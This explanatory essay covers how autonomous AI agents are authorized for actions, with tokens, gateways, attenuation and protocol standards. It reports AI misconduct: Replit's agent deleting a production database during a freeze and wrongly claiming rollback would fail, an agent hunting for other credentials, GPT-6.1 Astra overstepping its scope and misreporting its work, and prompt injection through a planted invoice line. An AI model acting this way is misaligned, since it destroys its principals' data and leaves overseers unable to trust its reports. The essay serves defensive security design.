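# How autonomous agents are authorized for specific actions without a person approving each one

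## What an authorization decision is, and why a person cannot make each one

Authorization is the part of computer security that determines whether a given identity may perform a given operation on a given resource. Computers have needed it since several people first shared one machine. For most of that time, the identity belonged either to a person or to a program whose author had fixed its behaviour in advance. An autonomous agent is also a program, today usually driven by a language model, but it chooses its own next step toward a goal somebody has set, such as paying an invoice, editing a customer record or deploying code. The person who set the goal does not know beforehand which calls the agent will make, and often is not watching when it makes them.

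A case from July 2025 shows the difficulty. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported, from Lemkin's posts, that the agent deleted a live (production) database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze". According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission, and SFist (2025) quoted another instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Lemkin later recovered the data by hand, although the agent had told him that a rollback would not work. Most of these details come only from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production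 database.

Much of the coverage quoted the agent's apologies, including its statement that it had "panicked". These are poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its conduct whether or not the account is right, and this one had just been wrong about the rollback. It is more useful to know that the deletion went through, since this shows that nothing between the agent and the database enforced the freeze, whatever form the freeze took. Masad announced better rollback, a planning-only mode and automatic separation of development from production databases. The separation is the one that bears on authorization, because it holds however the model interprets its instructions. An instruction enters the agent as text and makes some outputs more likely than others, while a check outside the agent determines what happens to a call after the agent has made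 it.

### Grants, tokens and the access matrix

Suppose a firm tells its accounts agent to pay invoice 4471, for €1,840, to an existing supplier by Friday. The firm is the *principal*, the person or organisation whose authority the agent uses. An *operation* is one concrete call with its arguments, here "transfer €1,840 to supplier S", not the general ability to transfer money. A *resource* is anything an operation reads or changes, here the firm's payment account, the supplier's record and the invoice file.

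Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization establishes whether that caller may perform a particular action. A bank can be certain that the caller is the accounts agent and still be right to refuse its request. When Lemkin's data was deleted, the caller was the right agent, but it should not have been able to perform that operation.

A *grant* is a recorded permission, with its conditions, that somebody gives before the action. It might be a line in the firm's permission system. A *token* is a signed or secret piece of data that the agent sends with the call to show that it holds a grant.

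The simplest way to represent a set of grants is the access matrix, which Butler Lampson described in *Protection* (1971). Each row is an identity, each column is a resource, and each cell lists the operations that identity may perform on that resource.

| | Invoice 4471 | Record of supplier S | Payment account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts agent | read | read | transfer |
| Finance manager | read, edit | read, edit | read, transfer |
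| Auditor | read | read | read |
| Marketing agent | | | |

An empty cell in the matrix means the identity has no permission to use that resource. A system can store the matrix by column, keeping a list with each resource of who may use it. It can also store the matrix by row, giving each identity evidence of what it may do. Tokens often store permissions by row.

The matrix is too coarse for an agent, though. The word "transfer" in the top right-hand cell permits a payment of €1,840 to supplier S, but it also permits a payment of €18,400 to a stranger, or the right payment made twice. The firm relies on training, job descriptions and the prospect of dismissal to keep a human bookkeeper from making such wrong payments. It has to write down more of the conditions for an agent.

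### From request to effect

Two components do the work when a call arrives. The *decision point* answers permit or deny, and the *enforcement point* lets the call through or stops it. For invoice 4471 the sequence might run as follows:

1. The model writes a structured request: the name of a tool, "transfer", with the amount, the payee and the invoice number.
2. The enforcement point, here a gateway in front of the bank's payment interface, holds the request, authenticates the caller and verifies the token.
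3. The gateway sends the identity, the operation, the resource and circumstances such as the time to the decision point, which compares them with the grants on record.
4. On a permit, the gateway forwards the call unchanged. On a denial, it returns a refusal to the agent and no money moves.
5. The bank executes the transfer. This is the *commit*, the moment at which the action takes lasting effect. After it the firm can record the payment or try to claw it back, but it can no longer prevent it.

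The gateway can only check payments that are sent through it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of permissions in the company's coding agent, describes an agent that hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. If the accounts agent can find a second bank credential that way, some of its payments will bypass the gateway, no matter how careful the gateway's rules are.

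Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the standard statement of what such a system should do for its owner in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Three of their eight design principles matter most for agents, including *least privilege* and *complete mediation*. Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job needs, which limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. An agent that pays existing suppliers, for example, doesn't need permission to create new ones. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing an earlier answer, because the caller's authority may have changed.

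The third is *default denial*, which they called fail-safe defaults. Access is refused unless it has been explicitly permitted. Their reason was that mistakes are then easier to notice. An administrator who leaves out a permission will hear from the person who was refused, but one who leaves out a prohibition may never learn that somebody got access. The argument is stronger for agents than it was for the programs of 1975, because nobody can list in advance every harmful call that a language model might compose.

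In *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text in a file, a web page or a tool's output to steer the agent from its principal's task to the attacker's. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads through the same channel, with nothing that reliably separates them. A line in the PDF of invoice 4471 saying that the supplier has changed banks, with a new account number, may be enough. Success rates vary greatly by model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Without permission checks, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic had an interest in that comparison, and a determined attacker can try far more than 72 scenarios.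 Even if attacks very rarely succeed, the firm still needs a gateway with a record of which account belongs to supplier S.

### The decision as a conjunction

The decision point should permit a call only if every one of several conditions holds:

$$\text{permit} = \text{identity} \land \text{audience} \land \text{scope} \land \text{purpose} \land \text{time} \land \text{limits} \land \lnot\,\text{valid objection}$$

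*Audience* here means the service that may accept the token, and *scope* means the operations and resources that the grant covers. For the invoice, the conditions come to this:

| Condition | What must hold for invoice 4471 | A call that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The caller is the accounts agent, acting for the firm | The marketing agent sends the same request |
| Audience | The token is for the bank's payment service | The agent presents its token for the invoice archive |
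| Scope | The grant covers transfers to existing suppliers | The payee is an account not on file |
| Purpose | The payment settles an invoice that is due | Supplier S receives €1,840 with no invoice behind it |
| Time | The grant is still in force | The agent tries again on Monday, after the grant has lapsed |
| Limits | The day's total stays under its ceiling, and 4471 is unpaid | The agent pays 4471 a second time |
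| No valid objection | Nobody entitled to stop the payment has done so | The finance manager has put a hold on supplier S |

Meeting one condition does not make up for failing another. A payment to the wrong account is denied even if the agent has proved its identity. Under default denial, a condition also fails if the decision point cannot evaluate it. If the ledger is down and the decision point cannot check whether 4471 is already paid, the payment waits.

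Each added condition can only shrink the set of permitted calls, and some of the calls it blocks will be legitimate. If each of the first six tests wrongly failed one legitimate payment in a hundred, independently of the others, the six together would block about 6% of legitimate payments. A firm that finds this intolerable will loosen some of the tests, so the accuracy of each test matters as much as having it.

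A person makes the decision earlier, when writing the grant, and the formula includes no step in which a person approves this particular call.

### Asking each time

An agent can wait for a person to decide whether to allow each action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which compares the research literature with five commercial agents, found that the commercial agents relied heavily on the user to enforce permissions at run time. The usual alternative was a second language model that approves actions in the user's place.

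The first problem with asking a person to approve each action is the number of requests. A firm with 400 supplier invoices a month, whose agent makes five consequential calls for each, would generate 2,000 requests. Reviewing them at twenty seconds each would take about eleven hours a month, and coding agents make far more requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and file systems, found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, users had let every action through without a prompt because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

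Requiring approval also slows agents down. An agent can compose its next call in seconds but then waits hours for a person who is in a meeting or asleep. Anthropic mentions customers who run research agents overnight and look at the finished work in the morning. Some deployments have no screen on which to ask for approval.

The third problem is that people who approve the same kind of request over and over stop reading it, which the security literature calls *approval fatigue*. In an undated account of auto mode, which it introduced on 24 March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, it was reporting 97%.

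A high approval rate is compatible with careful review. If 97% of the requests were harmless, approving those 97% would be right, and Anthropic acknowledges that most were probably harmless. Carelessness would show in how people respond to requests they should refuse, and two experiments from August 2026 provide evidence about this.

In Anthropic's study, a research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. That decline is the closest thing here to a direct measurement of fatigue. However, the testers had none of their own code at stake, which probably made them more casual than a developer on a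 real project. Anthropic also does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it did not, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have been the ones who click fastest. Anthropic published the result to support the automatic reviewer it was making the default.

The other experiment had milder results. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) randomly assigned people to different permission schemes and showed them agent actions that went beyond the task. Participants who were only asked at run time approved 96 of 238 such actions, or 40.3%. Participants who had first written their own permission policies approved 66.8%, but they saw only the actions that their policies routed to a prompt, so the gap does not isolate the effect of writing a policy. The study did not measure the effect of repetition. The group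 asked only at run time refused most of the overreaching actions, but a firm would still be unwise to rely on a control that lets through two in five.

The prompts are partly at fault for this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, the least informative presentation in use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains, and the prompt doesn't show that code. By contrast, when Claude Code presents whole plans, users reject 39% of them. Users are evidently reading the plans, though they may be rejecting designs they dislike more often than dangers they have spotted.

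Fatigue can affect more than a single approval, because tired users write standing permissions. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had created a rule that lets shell commands run without asking. Many of those rules covered whole script interpreters, which in practice allows any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A scheme meant to have a person approve every action thus leads to permissions far broader than anyone would have written deliberately, contrary to the principle of least privilege.

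Asking a person can still make sense for some actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. A finance manager has a fair chance of judging three unusual payments a week well if she sees the payee, the amount and the reason each one is unusual, and if something else has already decided the other two thousand requests.

### The agent's own restraint

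It would be convenient if the agent could make these decisions itself. A sufficiently well-behaved model would make no changes during a freeze, and would stop and ask when it was unclear whether an action was allowed. Developers train models to behave this way, and OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", or in how it reported its work to the user. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking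 back. According to the Wall Street Journal report that Rai cites, in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. Jain's statement gives no indication of how often the model overstepped.

Jain also gave a reason to expect the problem to recur. When a task runs into difficulty, Jain said, staying within scope trades off against "avoiding laziness", and GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. Suppose the bank rejects the invoice payment because supplier S has closed its old account. A lazy agent would give up, while a persistent one would search the firm's email for a newer account number, update the supplier's record and pay. Each step looks diligent, but if the email came from a fraudster, the firm has lost €1,840. Anthropic calls this conduct "overeager", meaning that the agent pursues the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic's log of such incidents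 includes an attempt to run migrations against a production database.

OpenAI's process worked in that its tests found the fault and the company held the model back, and a more restrained model does leave fewer bad calls for the gateway to catch. But a release decision concerns a model's general tendencies, not whether to authorize a particular payment. A firm that relied on restraint alone would also have to re-establish it for every new version. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, which makes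 good conduct in a test weaker evidence of good conduct at work.

If the decision point relies on the agent to report that invoice 4471 is unpaid, or that the new account belongs to supplier S, the agent is in effect approving its own payment. Because the agent may misreport these facts, the decision point has to get them from the ledger and the supplier file, and the agent must not be able to change either record before the payment is made.

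## Whose authority the agent uses, and which service may accept it

The gateway can look up supplier S's account in the supplier file, but it has to rely on the credentials sent with a call to identify who is behind it. What those credentials show depends on how the firm set up the agent. If the finance manager tells the accounts agent to pay invoice 4471, the agent could use her login, its own identity, or its own identity together with a record that it is acting for her, and the bank's log would look different in each case.

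| Arrangement | Entry in the bank's log | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | Finance manager transferred €1,840 to supplier S | Whether she or the agent made the call |
| Own identity | Accounts agent transferred €1,840 to supplier S | Who asked for the payment |
| On behalf of the user | Accounts agent, for the finance manager, transferred €1,840 to supplier S | Whether she asked for this particular payment |

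The quickest way to give an agent authority is to let it use a person's login. *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as already common, with people handing over both personal and company credentials. An agent with the finance manager's password can do everything she can do, and the firm cannot cut it off without locking her out too. Much the same happens when a developer runs an agent on a laptop under their own account. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to whoever operates them.

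Giving an agent only its own identity works well for a job that no individual asked for, such as a nightly search for overdue invoices, where the principal is the firm. It works badly once several people can instruct the agent. If the bank sees only the accounts agent's identity, anyone who can message the agent can pay suppliers.

Acting on behalf of the finance manager solves both problems, provided the decision point uses both names. It should permit only what the user and the agent may both do:

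$$P_{\text{call}} = P_{\text{user}} \cap P_{\text{agent}}$$

In the firm's access matrix, the finance manager may edit supplier S's record, but the accounts agent may only read it. Text hidden in an invoice therefore cannot get the agent to change S's bank details using her authority. An auditor may read the payment account, and the agent may transfer from it. The two have no permitted operation in common on that account, so an auditor who asks the agent to pay an invoice is refused.

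This rule seems too strict for programs that exist to do things their users cannot do directly. The best-known case of mixed-up authority is about one such program.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. The company kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory. The compiler had a licence to write files in that directory, because it recorded usage statistics there.
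2. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
3. The same directory held the company's billing records, which customers had no right to change.
4. One customer gave the name of the billing file as the place for the debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for the directory, and agreed.
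6. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Every check worked as designed. The compiler had authority from both the customer and its own licence, but when it opened a file it could not indicate which it was using. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of a name, so they could not give it the billing file unless they had the right to use that file themselves.

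The case also shows that the intersection rule should apply only to what a program does for its user. If it had governed everything the compiler did, the compiler could not have written its statistics, since customers had no right to write to that file either. The accounts agent should pay the invoice under both the finance manager's authority and its own, but write its activity log under its own alone. It should mark each call to show which authority applies.

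A language-model agent is easier to confuse than the compiler. The compiler took one file name from the customer, but prompt injection can change the payee, the amount and even which tool the agent chooses. Whether this causes harm depends on what the surrounding software does with the resulting call.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public source code of three toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment processor. The audit checked only whether, after the model emits a call, the toolkit compares the actual argument values with a policy and refuses the call if the policy does not cover them.

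None of the three does so by default. They all limit which tools an agent can see and describe the expected format of the arguments, but an account number in the right format will pass no matter who owns the account. A developer using Stripe's toolkit can also restrict the agent's key, but within that restriction the public code forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplied.

To demonstrate the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output that called for changing a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal dispatch made the change in a mock-up of the merchant system. ScopeGate, a checkpoint that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, blocked the same call because the attacker's account was not on a list that the operator had drawn up beforehand and that the model could not change.

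ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it. It also blocked all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking language model that adjusted to its refusals over 40 rounds. An earlier prototype had allowed a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value for which a test like "is this above the ceiling?" is always false. ScopeGate blocked none of ten legitimate calls, but ten is a very small sample. A gate that blocked one legitimate call in five would still have about an 11% chance of allowing all ten.

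The audit is more reliable than these scores because anyone can read the same versions of the code. But its finding applies only to defaults, and a developer can add the missing check. How urgently a developer needs to do so depends partly on the model. In Mellafe Zuvic's companion tests of 27 models, the cheaper ones that firms might use for high volumes attempted the unauthorized action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for flagship models.

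ScopeGate also leaves part of Hardy's problem unsolved. Its published procedure compares the arguments with the operator's list, but does not check whom the agent is acting for. Unless the operator loads a separate policy for each user, the auditor and the finance manager will get the same answer.

### Authority along a chain of agents

OAuth is the usual standard for issuing tokens so that people don't have to share passwords. Its *token exchange* extension, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020 as RFC 8693, covers acting on somebody's behalf. The accounts agent sends the authorization server, the service that issues tokens, one token representing the finance manager and another representing itself. If its policy allows the combination, the server returns a new token with the finance manager as the subject and the agent as the actor.

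Now suppose the accounts agent hands the transfer to a specialised payments agent. The payments agent makes an exchange of its own, and the record of actors nests:

```
{
  "sub": "finance-manager",
  "aud": "bank-payments",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "accounts-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" field names the agent making the call, and the inner one names the agent that passed it the work. RFC 8693 also allows an exchange that leaves the actor out, in which case the bank again can't tell from the token that an agent is acting for the user.

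Under RFC 8693, the bank must base its decision only on the subject and the current actor. Earlier actors in the chain are listed for information. So if the accounts agent may pay only existing suppliers, that restriction doesn't limit a payments agent with wider permissions, unless the authorization server narrowed the new token when issuing it. The standard leaves that narrowing to the server's policy.

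*Attenuation* makes the narrowing a rule: an agent can pass on a grant equal to its own or narrower, never wider. Arnar Birgisson and colleagues showed in *Macaroons* (2014) how a token can enforce this without a trip back to the server. A macaroon is a token with a list of conditions, which they called caveats, and a signature that depends on all of them in order. The issuer keeps a secret key $K$ and computes the first signature from the token's identifier. Each new caveat $c_i$ produces a new signature from the old one:

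$$s_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, \text{id}), \qquad s_i = \text{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

HMAC is a keyed hash. Anyone who holds $s_{i-1}$ can compute $s_i$, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from $s_i$ to $s_{i-1}$. Suppose the firm's gateway holds $K$, and the authority to pay invoice 4471 passes through three hops:

| Hop | Caveat added | Payments the token now permits |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway to accounts agent | The payee is in the supplier file | Any amount to any existing supplier |
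| Accounts agent to payments agent | The payee is supplier S | Any amount to supplier S |
| Payments agent to submission agent | The amount is at most €1,840 | Up to €1,840 to supplier S |

The submission agent receives all three caveats but only the last signature, $s_3$. If an attacker takes over the agent and tries to send S €18,400, the third caveat blocks the payment. Removing that caveat would require $s_2$, which the agent never had. Adding a looser caveat, such as "the amount is at most €50,000", would not help, because the gateway recomputes the signatures from $K$ and then requires every caveat to hold. The attacker can still pay S €1,840 twice, which limits across actions have to prevent.

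Macaroons also have drawbacks. Checking one requires the secret key, which is easy to share within a firm but awkward to share between firms. A later design called Biscuit avoids this problem by using public-key signatures. A macaroon need not name the agents that held it, so the log may lack the record of them that token exchange provides. Anyone who copies a macaroon can also use it, unless one of its caveats prevents this.

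### Which service may accept a token

Every service that receives a token gets a copy of it. Suppose the accounts agent fetches the PDF of invoice 4471 from the invoice service, using a token that the bank would also accept. A dishonest administrator or an intruder at the invoice service could copy the token and use it to order a transfer from the bank. The firm's money would be only as safe as the invoice service, which probably has much weaker defences than the bank.

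For this reason a token should name its audience, the service it is meant for. The bank must refuse a token meant for the invoice service, even if the signature is genuine and the caller is the right agent. RFC 8707, also from 2020, defines a standard way for the agent to request such a token. The agent includes a *resource indicator*, the address of the service it intends to call, and the authorization server can then issue a token for that service alone. Once the bank has accepted the token, the token's scope determines what the agent may do.

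Somebody who steals the bank token can still use it at the bank, even if its audience is restricted. Most tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for whoever presents them, and NIST warns that they are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. A *key-bound token* works only for a caller that can prove it holds a particular private key. Under DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession", RFC 9449, 2023), the token contains a fingerprint of the agent's public key. For each request, the agent signs a short proof covering the address it is calling and the time, which a thief who finds only the token in a log file cannot do. RFC 8705 instead ties the token to the certificate the agent uses to open its encrypted connection. Neither method helps against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent still has its key and will sign whatever it sends.

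Tool servers complicate the audience rule because they often call other services. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to these servers. Its June 2025 authorization specification forbids a server from accepting a token issued for a different service or passing on the token it received from the agent. A server that needs something from the bank must get a separate token for the bank. If it forwarded the agent's token, the bank would have to accept tokens meant for another service, and would log the tool server's call as the agent's.

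*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) reports that the MCP revision of 28 July 2026 makes resource indicators mandatory. Deployed servers lag behind the specification. The paper cites a study by Zhou and colleagues, who found that over 40% of 7,973 live MCP servers offered their tools with no authentication. They also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

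### Testing the pieces together

Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker controls everything the model outputs, and ask whether the agent can then exceed its delegated authority. They consider a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that acquires extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent. From these they derive eight requirements: a traceable chain of delegation, attenuation, key-bound tokens, enforcement outside the model, short token lifetimes, key rotation, revocation, and an audit trail that shows tampering.

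They then checked four frameworks against this list. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph to see whether its out-of-scope tool calls went through, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements by default. MCP met some in part, mainly through OAuth, but had no rule for narrowing authority as it passes from one agent to the next. The LangGraph result agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's audit.

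The paper also rates nine existing standards, none of which covers the whole list. The individual ratings need some caution, because one table credits MCP with partial support for key rotation and revocation, while another puts both outside its scope.

The proposed remedy is a *broker*, about 160 lines of Python that sit between agents and tools. Whenever one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token, with narrower permissions than the last and bound to the receiving agent's identity. It checks the token again at every tool call. The broker blocked all four threats and resisted eleven attacks on its design, such as stripping out caveats or using a token whose parent had been revoked. It accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, so checking every call adds little delay.

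Across 2,000 random scenarios in an environment with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 with an ordinary broad token, and 1.5 on average with the broker. Both numbers follow from the set-up, since the broad token permitted everything and the delegated tasks averaged 1.5 actions. But they illustrate how the possible damage from a broad token grows with every system the firm connects, while an attenuated token limits it to the size of the task.

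The claim that the broker "blocks" the confused deputy is harder to accept. Dantuluri and Sundi define that threat as an agent using authority it has for an end nobody intended. A broker that checks authority can stop such misuse only when it falls outside the narrowed grant. If the grant allows a payment of €1,840 to supplier S, and a forged reminder leads the agent to pay S for goods that never arrived, the broker will let the payment through. The firm has to catch that by checking the payment's purpose.

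The authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code. They did not run a live model, and they built the "default runtime" that failed all four threats themselves, without any of the eight protections. In one further test, an attacker who could present the victim's identity successfully used a stolen token. The authors expected this result, which shows that key-binding is only as reliable as the procedure that decides which program gets which key.

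### Who reads the answer

A bank can check the audience of a token before it moves money, but token checks don't prevent an agent's answer from reaching the wrong party. Suppose the finance manager asks the accounts agent, in a chat channel with forty members, how much the firm has paid supplier S this year. She and the agent are both allowed to read those records, so every lookup passes. The agent then posts the total in the channel, where the other thirty-nine members see it too, including a contractor who competes with S.

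The members of the channel are the *readers* of the output. A safe rule is that the agent may post information $d$ to a set of readers $R$ only if every one of them could have looked it up:

$$\text{post}(d, R) \Rightarrow \forall r \in R:\ r \text{ may read } d$$

When the contractor fails this test, the agent can send the figure to the finance manager privately. If the contractor then asks in the same thread which bank account S uses, the agent has to act on the contractor's behalf, even though the finance manager started the conversation. Membership can also change, and someone who joins the thread next month can read the earlier messages.

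Applying the rule is difficult because the checking software has to know which records went into an answer. A yearly total appears in no single invoice, and it may be more or less sensitive than any of them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for NIST by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), raises the open question of how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether a given user may see the result. One cautious approach is to label data as the agent reads it and give any answer the strictest label among its sources, though the agent will then sometimes withhold a harmless total. FIDES, a 2025 system that Dantuluri and Sundi mention, carries confidentiality labels through an agent's run and enforces them outside the model.

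A service with millions of users also has to keep their answers separate. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, from 18 November 2026, drew on internal posts by Meta employees about Muse, the company's consumer agent. Several employees had received messages that seemed meant for other people. One got two bank balances among his usual updates on fishing weather, although he had never discussed banking with Muse. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real, and Meta attributed many such messages to hallucination, models' tendency to make things up. An invented balance exposes nobody's account, but the recipient cannot tell whether it is real.

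### Where the standards stop

Within a single organisation, most of the necessary parts exist. The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed a project to show how existing standards apply to agents. It listed OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. It consisted mostly of questions, including how an agent proves its authority for a specific action and how to handle "on behalf of" cases. The project's first phase excluded external agents from untrusted sources. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a NIST session in November.

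Drawing on those comments, NIST argues in a later post that firms can already issue short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens with a restricted audience. It considers consumer agents harder because an online service has little control over the identity of its customers' agents and may not be able to tell an agent with a customer's password from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, is working on credentials that would link an agent to its user, but NIST describes that work as early. NIST eventually intends to produce a practice guide. The NCCoE summarizes the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invites feedback on a rolling basis.

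The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used standard for logging in to one service with an account from another, made a similar distinction in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). It found existing standards adequate for agents inside one organisation's systems, but considered delegation through several agents and across organisations unsolved.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents from different organisations give each other work, reached version 1.0 in March 2026. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* describes the protocol's rules and quotes the specification at length, though the AGNTCY project has its own identity service to promote. A2A requires authorization checks on every operation on a task. An agent that lacks authority can pause the task and request it, and the request can pass back along the chain of agents until it reaches a person.

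A2A does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how anyone revokes it. The working draft warns agents not to treat the pause itself as authorization for anything. A request also has no field for the operation the caller wants. The receiving agent infers the operation from ordinary text, so a decision point between two organisations has no operation to check against its rules. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller declares the operation. The declaration must only be able to narrow what the caller may already do, because otherwise an agent could gain authority by claiming it.

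### Amazon and Meta

The gap became the subject of a public dispute soon after Meta launched Muse, an assistant whose tasks include shopping for its users, on 8 September 2026. Bishop (2026) reported on 20 September, in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, that Amazon had blocked Muse from Amazon.com after asking Meta to remove the site from the assistant. According to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*, Amazon objected that Meta had not sought permission, that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials.

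Meta said that Muse can use passwords kept in secure storage without seeing them. Muse also asks users to confirm sensitive actions, and a second agent called Sentinel has to approve anything Muse sends online. If these safeguards work as Meta describes, they make a leaked password less likely. But Amazon's log still records that a customer signed in and placed an order, because Muse uses the customer's login. Amazon also cannot check the safeguards, which are all on Meta's side.

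Amazon's own remedy, requiring agents to identify themselves, is not much stronger. The requirement has been in its terms since 4 March 2026, according to FashionUnited's *US judge bans AI bot from shopping on Amazon*. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* explains that agents identify themselves by adding a snippet of text to their web requests. Any agent can leave the snippet out, and any program can copy it.

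In a sounder arrangement, Amazon would need to verify both that the caller is Meta's agent and that the customer had authorized Muse. An IETF draft called Client ID Metadata Documents could let Amazon identify the agent. The agent's identifier is a web address where its operator publishes its public keys, so the two companies need no prior registration. AGNTCY notes that MCP already recommends the draft for parties with no earlier relationship. To confirm the customer's authorization, Amazon would naturally ask the customer and then issue its own token to Muse, with the customer as subject, Muse as actor and Amazon as the audience.

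Amazon does not have to issue such a token. Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, reported on 25 November that the companies were in talks but had not reached an agreement, and that search results and advertising were two of the main issues. Advertising brings Amazon $68.6 billion a year, and an agent that goes straight to a product may never show its user an advertisement. A customer can delegate to Muse only what Amazon lets the customer do on its site, and Amazon's terms prohibit customers from sending an agent that does not identify itself. A shared protocol would let Amazon identify each agent and the customer it acts for, but Amazon could still refuse Muse access.

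## Scope: the operation and the resource

Once the bank has accepted the agent's token, it has to determine whether the token covers this particular call. An operation such as "transfer €1,840 to supplier S" has a kind $k$ (transfer), a resource $r$ that it acts on, and arguments $x$ such as the amount. The scope of a grant is the set $S$ of combinations that the grant covers:

$$\text{in scope}(k, r, x) \iff (k, r, x) \in S$$

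Hardly anyone lists the members of $S$ one by one. People write a description, such as "payments", and the grant then covers everything that fits it. Somebody who has a single payment in mind can easily permit thousands of others. How many depends on the *grain* of the description, meaning how much of the operation it fixes:

| Grain | A grant that covers invoice 4471 | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|
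| A whole service | Use the bank's payment service | Cancelling other payments, setting up standing orders, and any function the bank adds later |
| A kind of operation | Transfer money | Any amount, from any of the firm's accounts, to anybody |
| An operation on a named resource | Transfer from the payment account to supplier S | Paying S €18,400, or paying S every day |
| One operation with fixed arguments | Transfer €1,840 from the payment account to S's account on file, reference 4471 | Making the same payment twice, or making it after S has cancelled the invoice |

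A transfer involves two accounts, and the third grant names both. A grant that named only the firm's own account would still name a resource, but it would not restrict the payee, which is what a thief most wants to change.

Many real grants are coarse. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a practitioner's account of agents in regulated finance, describes tools for checking customers' identities that ran on broad service-account permissions. The identity system could not tie a credential to one agent's task. Nobody had abused the tools, but the agent could do more than any single case required, and the access review contained no justification for the excess. The toolkits that Mellafe Zuvic audited are also coarse by default, because they leave argument values unchecked.

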